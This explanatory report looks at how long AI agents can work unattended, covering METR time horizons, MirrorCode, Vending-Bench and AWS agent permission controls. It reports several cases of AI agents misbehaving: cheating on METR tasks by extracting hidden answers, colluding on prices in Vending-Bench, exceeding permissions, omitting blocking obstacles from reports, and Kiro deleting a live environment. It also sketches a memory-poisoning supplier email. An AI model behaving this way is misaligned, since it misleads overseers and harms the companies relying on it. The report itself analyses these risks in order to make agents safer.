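In late 2025, Anthropic said that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a workplace chat app like Slack, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 1 hour 53 minutes. Both figures can be true because the first measures running time, and an agent can spend 30 hours on a job made up of many small parts, or spend half of those hours fixing its own mistakes.

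Agents often work faster than people. In a 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours on a programming job that would probably take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

The contract agent's owner most needs to know how many of the 365 supplier emails the agent will mishandle. The owner can't work that out from how long the agent is in service, which might be a year, or from how long each email would take a person, which might be a quarter of an hour.

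### Tasks timed on people

METR calls its measure a time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that took one expert an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

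P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon, h, is the task length at which P is 0.5. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter task length at which P is 0.8.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80 per cent horizon on METR's chart as 4 hours. If the 50 per cent horizon is exactly 16 hours, b equals 1. On that curve, a task that takes a person a 40-hour week would have a 29 per cent chance of success, and one that takes a working year of 2,000 hours would have less than a 1 per cent chance.

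For unattended work, the high-reliability end of the curve matters more. The same formula gives 99 per cent success only on tasks of about ten minutes, and 99.9 per cent on tasks of about one minute. These figures are illustrations rather than METR results. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the answer.

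METR published its latest results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the main result is that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025.

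If the faster rate continued, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to 2,000 in about 20 months. A model could then attempt tasks that take a person a year of work, presumably succeeding on about half of them.

A horizon measures how hard a task is, so even this would not amount to a year of unattended operation. METR, for example, counts 1,000 separate hour-long maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people could each solve one without talking to each other. By the same reasoning, answering supplier emails all year is a short task repeated many times, and even a model with a modest horizon might manage it. A single year-long negotiation is a long task in METR's sense if each offer depends on understanding the earlier ones.

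### Why longer horizons are hard to measure

By May, METR had nearly run out of tasks hard enough for the best models. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite took people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that any measurement above that was unreliable. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. Many of the human times were also estimates, as METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

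The November update adds much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. That should help with the shortage, but new tasks won't stop models from cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. Customers would have a similar problem if they judged an agent by a score it could improve without doing the work.

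Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This also makes the ten-minute figure for 99 per cent success shaky, because a ten-minute task might be hardly any easier for the model than a half-hour one.

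METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks punish mistakes. The contract agent has to deal with a supplier who wants a higher price, no computer can score its letters, and accepting a bad offer may be hard to undo. The benchmark results do show rapid progress on one kind of work, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that they provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. But they are a poor guide to purchasing. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when evaluators assessed the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

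Some of the new tasks in November required judgement. METR had models design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A horizon of years would be hard to interpret. In a January post on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job with no feedback. It concluded that the question has no right answer because its tasks are self-contained and include no back-and-forth with people. Most human jobs that last months require working with others. A one-year horizon would therefore leave unclear whether the contract agent could work for a year without a manager to answer its questions.

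### The same kind of agent on ordinary work

OpenAI has measured how often agents complete the tasks that its own researchers give them, which is closer to a customer's experience. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, the success rate without human help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

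This is fast progress, but people still often steered the work. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. An agent that works while its owner sleeps would have to do without that help or wait for it.

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing some of the code that serves models to users. Monitoring is probably the closest of these to a standing assignment, since the agent watches for something to happen and responds.

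Naam uses company data to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time, and gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. METR's chart shows 4 hours for Mythos Preview at the same success rate, fifteen times the OpenAI figure. The comparison is rough, because Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools, and because METR's human times come from people new to the task, who can take much longer than the specialists who normally do such work. Naam cites an estimate that this could explain a tenfold gap.

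If each supplier email would take a person 16 minutes, the curve for Mythos Preview implies about 6 failures in a year of 365 emails, while Naam's estimate implies 73. Supplier emails may be easier than AI research, so 73 could be too high, but a company that planned for 6 failures and got 73 would have a serious problem.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six leading models on its own staff's work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard it sets for an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI ability.

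### Nineteen days of programming

The longest unattended run considered here comes from *MirrorCode*, a coding benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original program and study its output, but it has no internet access. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of which the agent never sees while it works.

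A model worked on one of the largest tasks for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600. At that rate, a full year would cost about $50,000. Epoch AI's overview does not say whether the run succeeded. On AgentCore, a 19-day job would outlast a runtime instance and need at least one handover.

The 14-hour run mentioned above was also part of MirrorCode, and its outcome is clearer. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on an obscure command for date annotations. That is excellent work for the money, though the failure could matter to a customer who depended on that command.

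Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that at least one run was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs. This measures what agents can do at their best, not how reliably they do it. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in five, but a company that gives it the job once has a 50 per cent chance of failure. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task* reports that Opus 4.7 had the highest score on the benchmark, at 56 per cent, and that every model failed the most complex tasks.

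Models may also have memorised some of these programs during training, because the originals are open source. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they had memorised. It thinks memorisation might have helped but did not dominate the results.

MirrorCode is good evidence that agents can stay on one job for days under favorable conditions. The goal never changes, and whenever the agent is unsure, it can run the original program and compare the output, whereas the contract agent has no perfect letter to check its own against.

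### A simulated year and a real shop

Vending-Bench 2, from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, looks more like the job Wood has in mind. An agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes suppliers that try to cheat the agent, late or missing deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Each model runs five times.

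A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or 8 to 16 per simulated day, according to the online summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. That is somewhat fewer than the 20 daily steps assumed for the contract agent. The model can use only about 69,000 tokens of context at a time. The benchmark automatically drops older material, but the agent can keep notes and set reminders. Each run produces 60 to 100 million output tokens, according to the same summary, which would cost $2,000 to $3,300 at the Bedrock price for GPT-5.6 Sol.

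The summary lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, with an average balance of $7,204. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. Agents have therefore completed thousands of steps without going bankrupt, but earned perhaps a ninth of what a good human player might.

In a newer version, three models ran competing machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Without supervision, the models began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. An agent that coordinated prices on a company's behalf could expose the company to legal action for price-fixing, a risk the score does not measure.

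Agents found real customers harder to handle than simulated ones. In 2025, as part of Anthropic's Project Vend, one Claude agent ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices, with a second agent as its chief executive. According to Futurism, it started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish, and ended in financial ruin. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this is weak evidence of how an agent would run a kiosk now, but it suggests that a second agent of the same kind may not supervise the first one well.

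### How long runs go wrong

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). A model trained specifically to remember them kept to its instructions for longer. OpenAI did not give the size of either effect. Compaction is a likely cause, but a model may also overlook an instruction that is still in a very long history. Repeating the 3 per cent limit in every day's prompt would guard against both.

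A wrong memory can do more harm than a missing one, because the agent has no reason to look further. If it recorded a supplier's price cap as 5 per cent instead of 3 and consulted the record once a week, it would rely on the mistake about 50 times in a year. It would also repeat the wrong figure in its own letters, and a later search of the files would then seem to confirm it. The Vending-Bench scores can't show how often this happens, since a low balance might come from a bad note or from a poor pricing decision.

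An agent's goals can also drift. Clark describes an OpenAI model that was told to post its results only to Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub, and the model posted them there instead. The contract agent will read suppliers' instructions every day, and some will conflict with its owner's.

OpenAI has since tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task exceed their permissions. Its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a rate of 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement, but a score of zero doesn't rule out the behaviour, since even 300 clean trials would be compatible with a true rate of 1 per cent. Progress may also be uneven. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, calls "mission creep" common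 with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. This is one user's judgement, and OpenAI's own tests found the newer model about as well behaved as GPT-6 Astra on most measures.

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports one exception. In two tests, both models more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety summary, released with the models and quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also describes them as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI says instructions it added to Codex substantially reduce the omissions. Customers of Bedrock Managed Agents may benefit too, if AWS's version of the harness includes the same instructions.

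This may be the most troublesome failure for an unattended agent. Suppose a supplier's website rejects the contract agent's password, so the agent cannot open the new price list. An employee can fix the problem in five minutes if the agent reports it, but if the agent writes "no action needed", the company may pay the higher price for months. Such reports also undermine the easiest form of supervision, reading the agent's summary instead of its work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes a related problem at OpenAI, where work that seemed finished could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct.

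### A year without a mistake

Small error rates add up over a long run. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, the chance that n steps all succeed is p^n:

| Steps | 99% per step | 99.9% per step | 99.99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (one day for the contract agent) | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 7,300 (one year for the contract agent) | Almost zero | 0.07% | 48% |
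| 10,000 | Almost zero | 0.005% | 37% |

An agent that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes 1,000 steps without a mistake a little more than a third of the time, and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts. To have an even chance of a year without a mistake, the contract agent could average only one mistake in about 10,500 steps. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds could average only one mistake in about 4.5 million steps.

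The calculation is correct, but few customers need to know the odds of a run with no mistakes. In a standing assignment, a mistake one day need not affect the next. At 99.9 per cent reliability per step, the contract agent would have about seven bad days a year, and its owner might be quite happy with that if none of them involved a large order. The Vending-Bench agents almost certainly made many mistakes over thousands of steps, but the better ones still made money.

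Agents can also catch their own errors. If the contract agent rereads each letter against the contract and corrects nine mistakes out of ten, its effective reliability rises from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, and its chance of a year without mistakes rises from 0.07 to 48 per cent. Self-checking works best when the agent has something reliable to check against, as in MirrorCode, because a model that misread clause 14 the first time may well misread it again.

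That points to a deeper problem with the formula, which is that errors are not independent. In METR's analysis of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If runs had been independent, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, a task would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of six successes in six runs.

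A company with many similar jobs can benefit if an agent's errors are concentrated in a few of them. Suppose it has 100 suppliers and the agent handles 99 per cent of their daily emails correctly. If the errors were independent, any one supplier would have a 2.6 per cent chance of a year without a mistake. But if the agent always misreads one unusual contract and handles the others perfectly, 99 suppliers will have a year without mistakes. The company can find the bad case with a few days of checking and give it to a person. Retrying would not help, since the agent would fail in the same way each time.

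Dependence can also make reliability worse than the formula implies. One false note in memory can lead to many more errors, and an agent that has hidden an obstacle may build the next week's work on a result that doesn't exist. A standing assignment with a fresh prompt each day limits this spread, unless the agent saves its mistakes to the company's files. An early error in a chained session has much longer to spread.

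### What a year's record would need to include

There appears to be no public record of an agent doing useful work for a year that also counts its errors and the help it received. The 19-day MirrorCode run lasted about a twentieth of a year, and Vending-Bench's year is simulated. Some company may well have had an agent answering routine messages since AWS released AgentCore in July 2025, but the agent's start date alone would be little evidence that it worked reliably.

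For a standing assignment, a company could gather the evidence in much less than a year by running many agents at once. If an agent handles 3,000 emails without a mistake, its owner can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below one in 1,000, as long as the emails are typical of those to come. One contract agent that handles an email a day would need more than eight years to get through that many, while a hundred of them would need a month. Somebody would have to check every email for mistakes.

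Running many agents in parallel cannot replace a long test of memory. Testing a hundred agents for a month each only measures how well they remember things for a month. Checking whether an agent still knows in December why it accepted a discount in January requires running it through a year of real or simulated correspondence and then asking it.

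## December 2026: limits on agents' permissions, and a similar service for Claude

On 1 December 2026, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued in his keynote at re:Invent, the company's annual conference, that customers who cannot trust an agent will give it only small tasks (Albertson, 2026, *Agents at the center*). By that reasoning, a company might let the contract agent sort emails but probably not place orders.

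Garman backed the argument with a calculation, quoted in ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. An agent that makes a mistake in 0.1 per cent of its loops has "about a 35% success rate" over 1,000 loops. Garman's examples, such as moving money, require a run without mistakes, though emailing suppliers rarely does.

For now, companies mostly deal with the risk by having people check agents' actions. In Expansión's *Limitar los agentes de IA los haría inservibles* (2026), Julia White, AWS's marketing chief, says employees still review and approve them in processes their companies had meant to automate. Five minutes of checking a day already costs more than running the contract agent, so AWS has a commercial reason to offer something cheaper.

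### What a long life adds to the risk

The contract agent needs access whenever a supplier writes, unlike an agent that finishes its work in ten minutes. The easiest way to provide that access is a key that never expires, but anyone who copies the key can still use it months later. IBM's *Agentic AI identity management*, a page that promotes IBM's own security products, lists such standing credentials among the main gaps in how companies control agents.

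Permissions also tend to accumulate. Suppose the company lets the agent read suppliers' bank details in March to settle one disputed payment. Nothing breaks if the permission stays, so nobody removes it. After a few years of added permissions, an attacker who tricks the agent could get access to far more than the agent's job requires.

Memory gives an attacker more time. A supplier's email might include the sentence "as agreed, the price cap is now 6 per cent". An agent that forgets everything overnight could fall for this once, but one that saves the sentence as a fact may rely on it months later, when the email is no longer in the prompt and the false cap looks like the company's own record. The damage may come so late that nobody connects it with the email.

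Eventually the employee who set up the agent moves on, and nobody remembers what it was supposed to do. Expansión cites a 2026 survey by SAP LeanIX in which 98 per cent of organisations had deployed agents or planned to. Only 17 per cent could see how their agents performed and whether they followed the rules, and 48 per cent had not clearly defined who was responsible for managing them. SAP LeanIX sells software for tracking companies' technology, so it benefits from such findings, but even a much smaller gap in oversight would be a problem for agents that keep running after their owners change jobs.

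### An identity for each agent

AWS customers control access through roles, which are named sets of permissions. If fifty agents share one role, they all have the same permissions, and the logs may not show which one placed an order. At re:Invent, AWS introduced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and subagent its own verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*.

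Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes how the preview works. AWS assigns the identity using information from the service that runs the agent, so the agent doesn't need a permanent password to prove its identity. Customers can write access rules for that one identity, and CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, attributes actions to it. The agent can also log in to services outside AWS with short digital certificates or tokens based on the identity.

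The contract agent goes through about 365 microVMs a year, so its identity has to outlast each of them. AWS designed AgentCore's identities for this. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* calls them a "stable anchor point" that stays the same wherever the agent runs and whatever kind of credential it uses. But the identity can also remain after the job ends, so somebody still has to delete it.

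When an agent acts for an employee, AWS recommends limiting it to that employee's permissions. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) gives the example of sales and finance staff who use the same agent. Each request includes the employee's department, and the database returns only the records that department may see. A malicious document could trick an agent acting for a salesperson into requesting finance data, but the database would not return it.

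This works less well for a standing assignment. When a supplier's email activates the contract agent, no employee has made a request, so the agent needs its own permissions.

### Rules outside the agent

Albertson quotes Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, as saying at re:Invent, "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions." AWS had offered a way to enforce this since March, when it made Policy, a service in AgentCore, generally available. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes how Gateway, which connects agents to tools, intercepts each request and allows or denies it under the customer's written rules. The check is ordinary software rather than a model, so the agent cannot persuade it to change a decision.

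The original rules used Cedar, a language that evaluates each request separately. Cedar can forbid orders above $10,000, but it cannot require that a manager approve an order first, because it has no record of earlier events. The limits companies want for agents often concern sequences of actions (InfoQ, 2026). AWS therefore added Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with rules about an agent's recent actions. A Dogwood rule can require an earlier event, count events or add up amounts.

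AWS Greenlight, the new service at re:Invent, is in preview and helps customers write these rules. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) explains the process. Greenlight starts by denying the agent all tools and network destinations. The company chooses which to allow and supplies material such as purchasing procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls, which a language model uses to draft rules.

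Greenlight checks the drafts with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to prove whether something follows from a set of rules. A proof covers every case the rules describe, not just the cases that were tested. For example, if one rule lets the contract agent read bank details and another lets it email anyone, Greenlight could flag that together they would allow the agent to leak those details. Before approving a new rule, employees can see which past calls it would have blocked.

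Approved rules run either in Gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that confines the agent's software. Gateway can apply rules only to calls that pass through it. If the agent can run commands on its own machine, a rule in Gateway will not stop it from deleting a file there.

Clubic's *AWS lâche les IA Mythos et GPT-6 Cyber sur les agents fantômes* describes an extension to Continuum, AWS's automated security service, that searches for agents nobody has declared. The extension, also in preview, covers AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and works by reading code and detecting the machines and data sources that agents use. For each agent, it lists the model, the software framework and the data the agent can access. A security team could find the contract agent two years after its owner left and notice that it can still read bank details, but would still need to find out whether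 anyone wanted it to have that access.

### One purchase order

Suppose a supplier offers 1,000 units at a discounted $12 each, and the contract agent decides to accept. The order totals $12,000, and the company's rule for any order above $10,000 requires a manager's approval, given within the previous hour for the same supplier and quantity. This rule closely follows a sample one in AWS's *Temporal policies* for selling shares.

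When the email arrives, the company's software calls the agent through Gateway and attaches an identifier for a policy session, a group of related calls whose history the rules can use. The policy session is separate from the session on the agent's machine. AgentCore carries the identifier between steps in a signed token that the agent cannot alter and that expires after 15 minutes, according to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*.

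The agent calls the ordering tool. Gateway finds no approval and denies the request. The agent then calls an approval tool, which sends the manager a request and returns the answer. The company has to route the approval through the agent because AWS keeps a separate history for each caller. If the manager approved the order in a different program under the manager's own login, Gateway would not find the approval in the agent's history.

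Once the approval is in the history, the outcome depends on what the agent asks for:

| The agent's next request | Decision under this rule |
|---|---|
| Order 1,000 units, 40 minutes after the approval | Allow |
| Order 1,500 units, 40 minutes after the approval | Deny, because the quantity has changed |
| Order 1,000 units on Monday, after approval on Friday | Deny, because the approval is too old |
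| Order the same 1,000 units again, ten minutes after the first order | Allow, because the approval still matches |

In the last row, the rule permits a repeat order because it checks only whether a matching approval exists, not whether the agent has already used it. AWS's sample rule would likewise permit the same share sale twice within an hour. To prevent this, the company needs another rule that counts orders. The count includes the current request, so a limit of one allows the first order and blocks the second.

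A counting rule could also help when a machine fails before the supplier's confirmation arrives. The policy history is not stored on the failed machine, so the rule would still block a new machine from repeating the order within its time limit. This works only if the company's software reuses the identifier, since a new policy session starts with an empty history.

If Gateway allows the order, the purchasing system can still apply its own checks, and AWS logs the action under the agent's identity. AWS charges $0.000025 for each Gateway check, so even if all 20 of the contract agent's daily steps were tool calls, a year of checks would cost about 18 cents.

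### What the rules miss

A Dogwood rule can look back at most 24 hours, which is a serious limit for an agent meant to run for years. If the agent splits a $12,000 purchase into two $6,000 orders, one on Monday and one on Wednesday, no rule about its recent actions can add them together. An approval given on Friday will also have expired by Monday, however the company writes the rule.

The company can get around this by keeping approvals and monthly totals in its purchasing software, which has no such limit. It may want to do so anyway, because adding or changing a Dogwood rule ends all open policy sessions and clears their history. An agent waiting for a manager's reply at that moment would have to ask again.

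Some useful rules are also hard to apply to agents that work with outsiders. AWS suggests blocking all external messages after an agent has read sensitive data. This is sensible for a healthcare agent that reads patient records, but it would stop the contract agent from working, because its job is to read confidential contracts and then write to suppliers.

A proof covers only the rule as written. Garman told the re:Invent audience that mathematical logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation", but a model can misinterpret the company's procedures earlier, when it turns them into rules. For example, it might leave delivery charges out of the $10,000 limit, and a busy employee might approve the rule. Le Goff notes in *AWS Greenlight veut empêcher un agent IA d'agir avant les vérifications obligatoires* that a technical check cannot supply an important condition missing from the company's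 procedure.

The rules also don't check whether an allowed action is a good idea. Suppose the agent reads an old stock report, concludes that the company is short of parts and asks for 1,000 more. The manager trusts the summary and approves. The order passes every check, and the company ends up with parts it doesn't need. A false note in memory can also lead to a bad action that the rules allow. A hard limit of 3 per cent on price rises would block an offer based on the invented 6 per cent cap, but a limit like that wouldn't stop the agent from paying an invoice because a note falsely records that the supplier has delivered.

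The rules also cannot make the agent act. If the agent overlooks the deadline for objecting to a price rise, there is no call for Gateway to block.

Greenlight therefore only partly addresses Garman's calculation. When a rule blocks a mistake, the step has still failed, and the agent may have to find another way or call for help. The rules make failures safer, which is valuable for payments, but they don't make the agent better at reading contracts.

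### The Kiro outage

An outage at AWS shows how an agent can cause damage with valid permissions. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers let Kiro make changes to a system, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and nobody else had to approve the change.

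Amazon disputed this account. It blamed user error, saying that misconfigured access controls had given the engineer broader permissions than expected and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the incident affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one region in mainland China. Amazon also denied the newspaper's report that a second incident had affected AWS.

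The disagreement is mainly about blame. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but most engineers would probably hesitate before deleting it as a repair. In either case, requiring a second person's approval to delete a live system would have helped, and Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review for access to such systems. Greenlight could enforce a rule like that, but only if someone thought to add it before the outage.

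Kiro had permission for one task, with an engineer nearby. The contract agent would have its permissions all year, mostly unsupervised, so an excessive permission would give it many more opportunities to do harm.

### Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock

On the day of Garman's keynote, AWS also began a preview of Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, a service much like the one it had built with OpenAI. Anthropic built the service and tuned it for Claude, and AWS operates it, according to oaoage. An agent's tools and code run in the customer's own AWS account, and its inputs and outputs stay within AWS. Suggested uses include updating old software, responding to security incidents and collecting evidence for audits.

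Anthropic had launched Claude Managed Agents on its own platform in April. At the time, the service ran only on Anthropic's infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches managed infrastructure for autonomous AI agents*. Customers could later reach it through their AWS accounts using the Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic still runs that version, while AWS handles login, access control and billing, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. AWS operates the December service itself, which matters most to companies whose rules keep data with an approved cloud provider.

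Anthropic's harness does many of the same jobs as OpenAI's. It runs the agent loop, caches repeated prompts and compacts long histories, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*. The two services on Bedrock compare as follows:

| | Bedrock Managed Agents | Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Models and harness | OpenAI's models with the Codex harness | Anthropic's models and harness |
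| Operator | AWS | AWS |
| Advertised duration | "Long-running assignments" | Long tasks with many steps |
| Computing | AgentCore by default | The customer's AWS account |
| Permissions | An AWS identity for each agent | AWS access rules for each agent and session |
| Price of the service itself | None published | No charge beyond models and AWS resources |
| Status in December 2026 | Public preview | Preview in 14 regions |

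Neither service promises agents that run for years. Anthropic said in April that sessions on its own platform could run for hours, while OpenAI says its Agents API keeps agents running for days. These figures don't show that OpenAI's agents can run longer, because the companies may be measuring duration differently and both save an agent's work so that it can continue later.

Permissions look similar too, since both services rely on AWS's access controls and logs. The main practical difference is pricing. A customer of the Claude service at least knows what it will pay for, though the total still depends on how many tokens the agent uses. This should matter somewhat to the customers who, ITPro reports, told Garman that unpredictable costs can stop them from deploying an agent.

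### How rivals charge

On its own platform, Anthropic charges for the time a session is active. At launch, the price was $0.08 an hour, plus the usual price of tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Managed Agents bring execution and control to AI agent workflows* (2026). At that hourly rate, the contract agent's five minutes a day would cost about $2.40 a year, compared with about $6 for computing on AgentCore. An agent that woke every hour and worked for three minutes would cost $35 a year, compared with $53 to $104 on AgentCore, depending on the settings.

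AgentCore can be cheaper than Anthropic's platform for an agent that works continuously but often waits for a model, because it doesn't charge for the processor during the wait. A year of continuous work would cost about $701 on Anthropic's platform, if waiting counts as active time. At AgentCore's V1 rates, the same year would cost about $991 for an agent with one virtual processor and 2.5 GB of memory if it never waited, and $599 if it waited half the time. Tokens would probably cost far more than either platform's charges.

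In 2025, Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service charged nothing beyond the cost of the models and tools an agent used, much like the new Claude service on Bedrock. Google's Agent Engine billed for processor and memory time, as AgentCore does. Both companies may have changed their terms since, but customers could already pay for agents based on use well before Wood spoke of "elastic pricing".

### What sets the OpenAI project apart

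By December 2026, much of Wood's description applied to more than one product. The Claude service is also a fully managed harness from the company that trains the model, and it runs on AWS and is billed by use. A customer could build Wood's small, specialised agents on either service, or on AgentCore with almost any model. OpenAI's involvement has little effect on the cost of adding one more agent.

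The joint engineering is more distinctive. If joint training makes agents better at using AWS's memory and tools, or Trainium makes their tokens cheaper, the OpenAI service could have an advantage that rivals would find hard to copy. The companies have not yet published a comparison that shows such an advantage.

Wood's goal of agents that run for years has not yet been met, and AWS's new controls suggest that much would have to change before a customer could rely on an agent for that long. The contract agent can store a supplier's promise for as long as the company wants, but the rules that check the agent's orders can look back only to the previous day.
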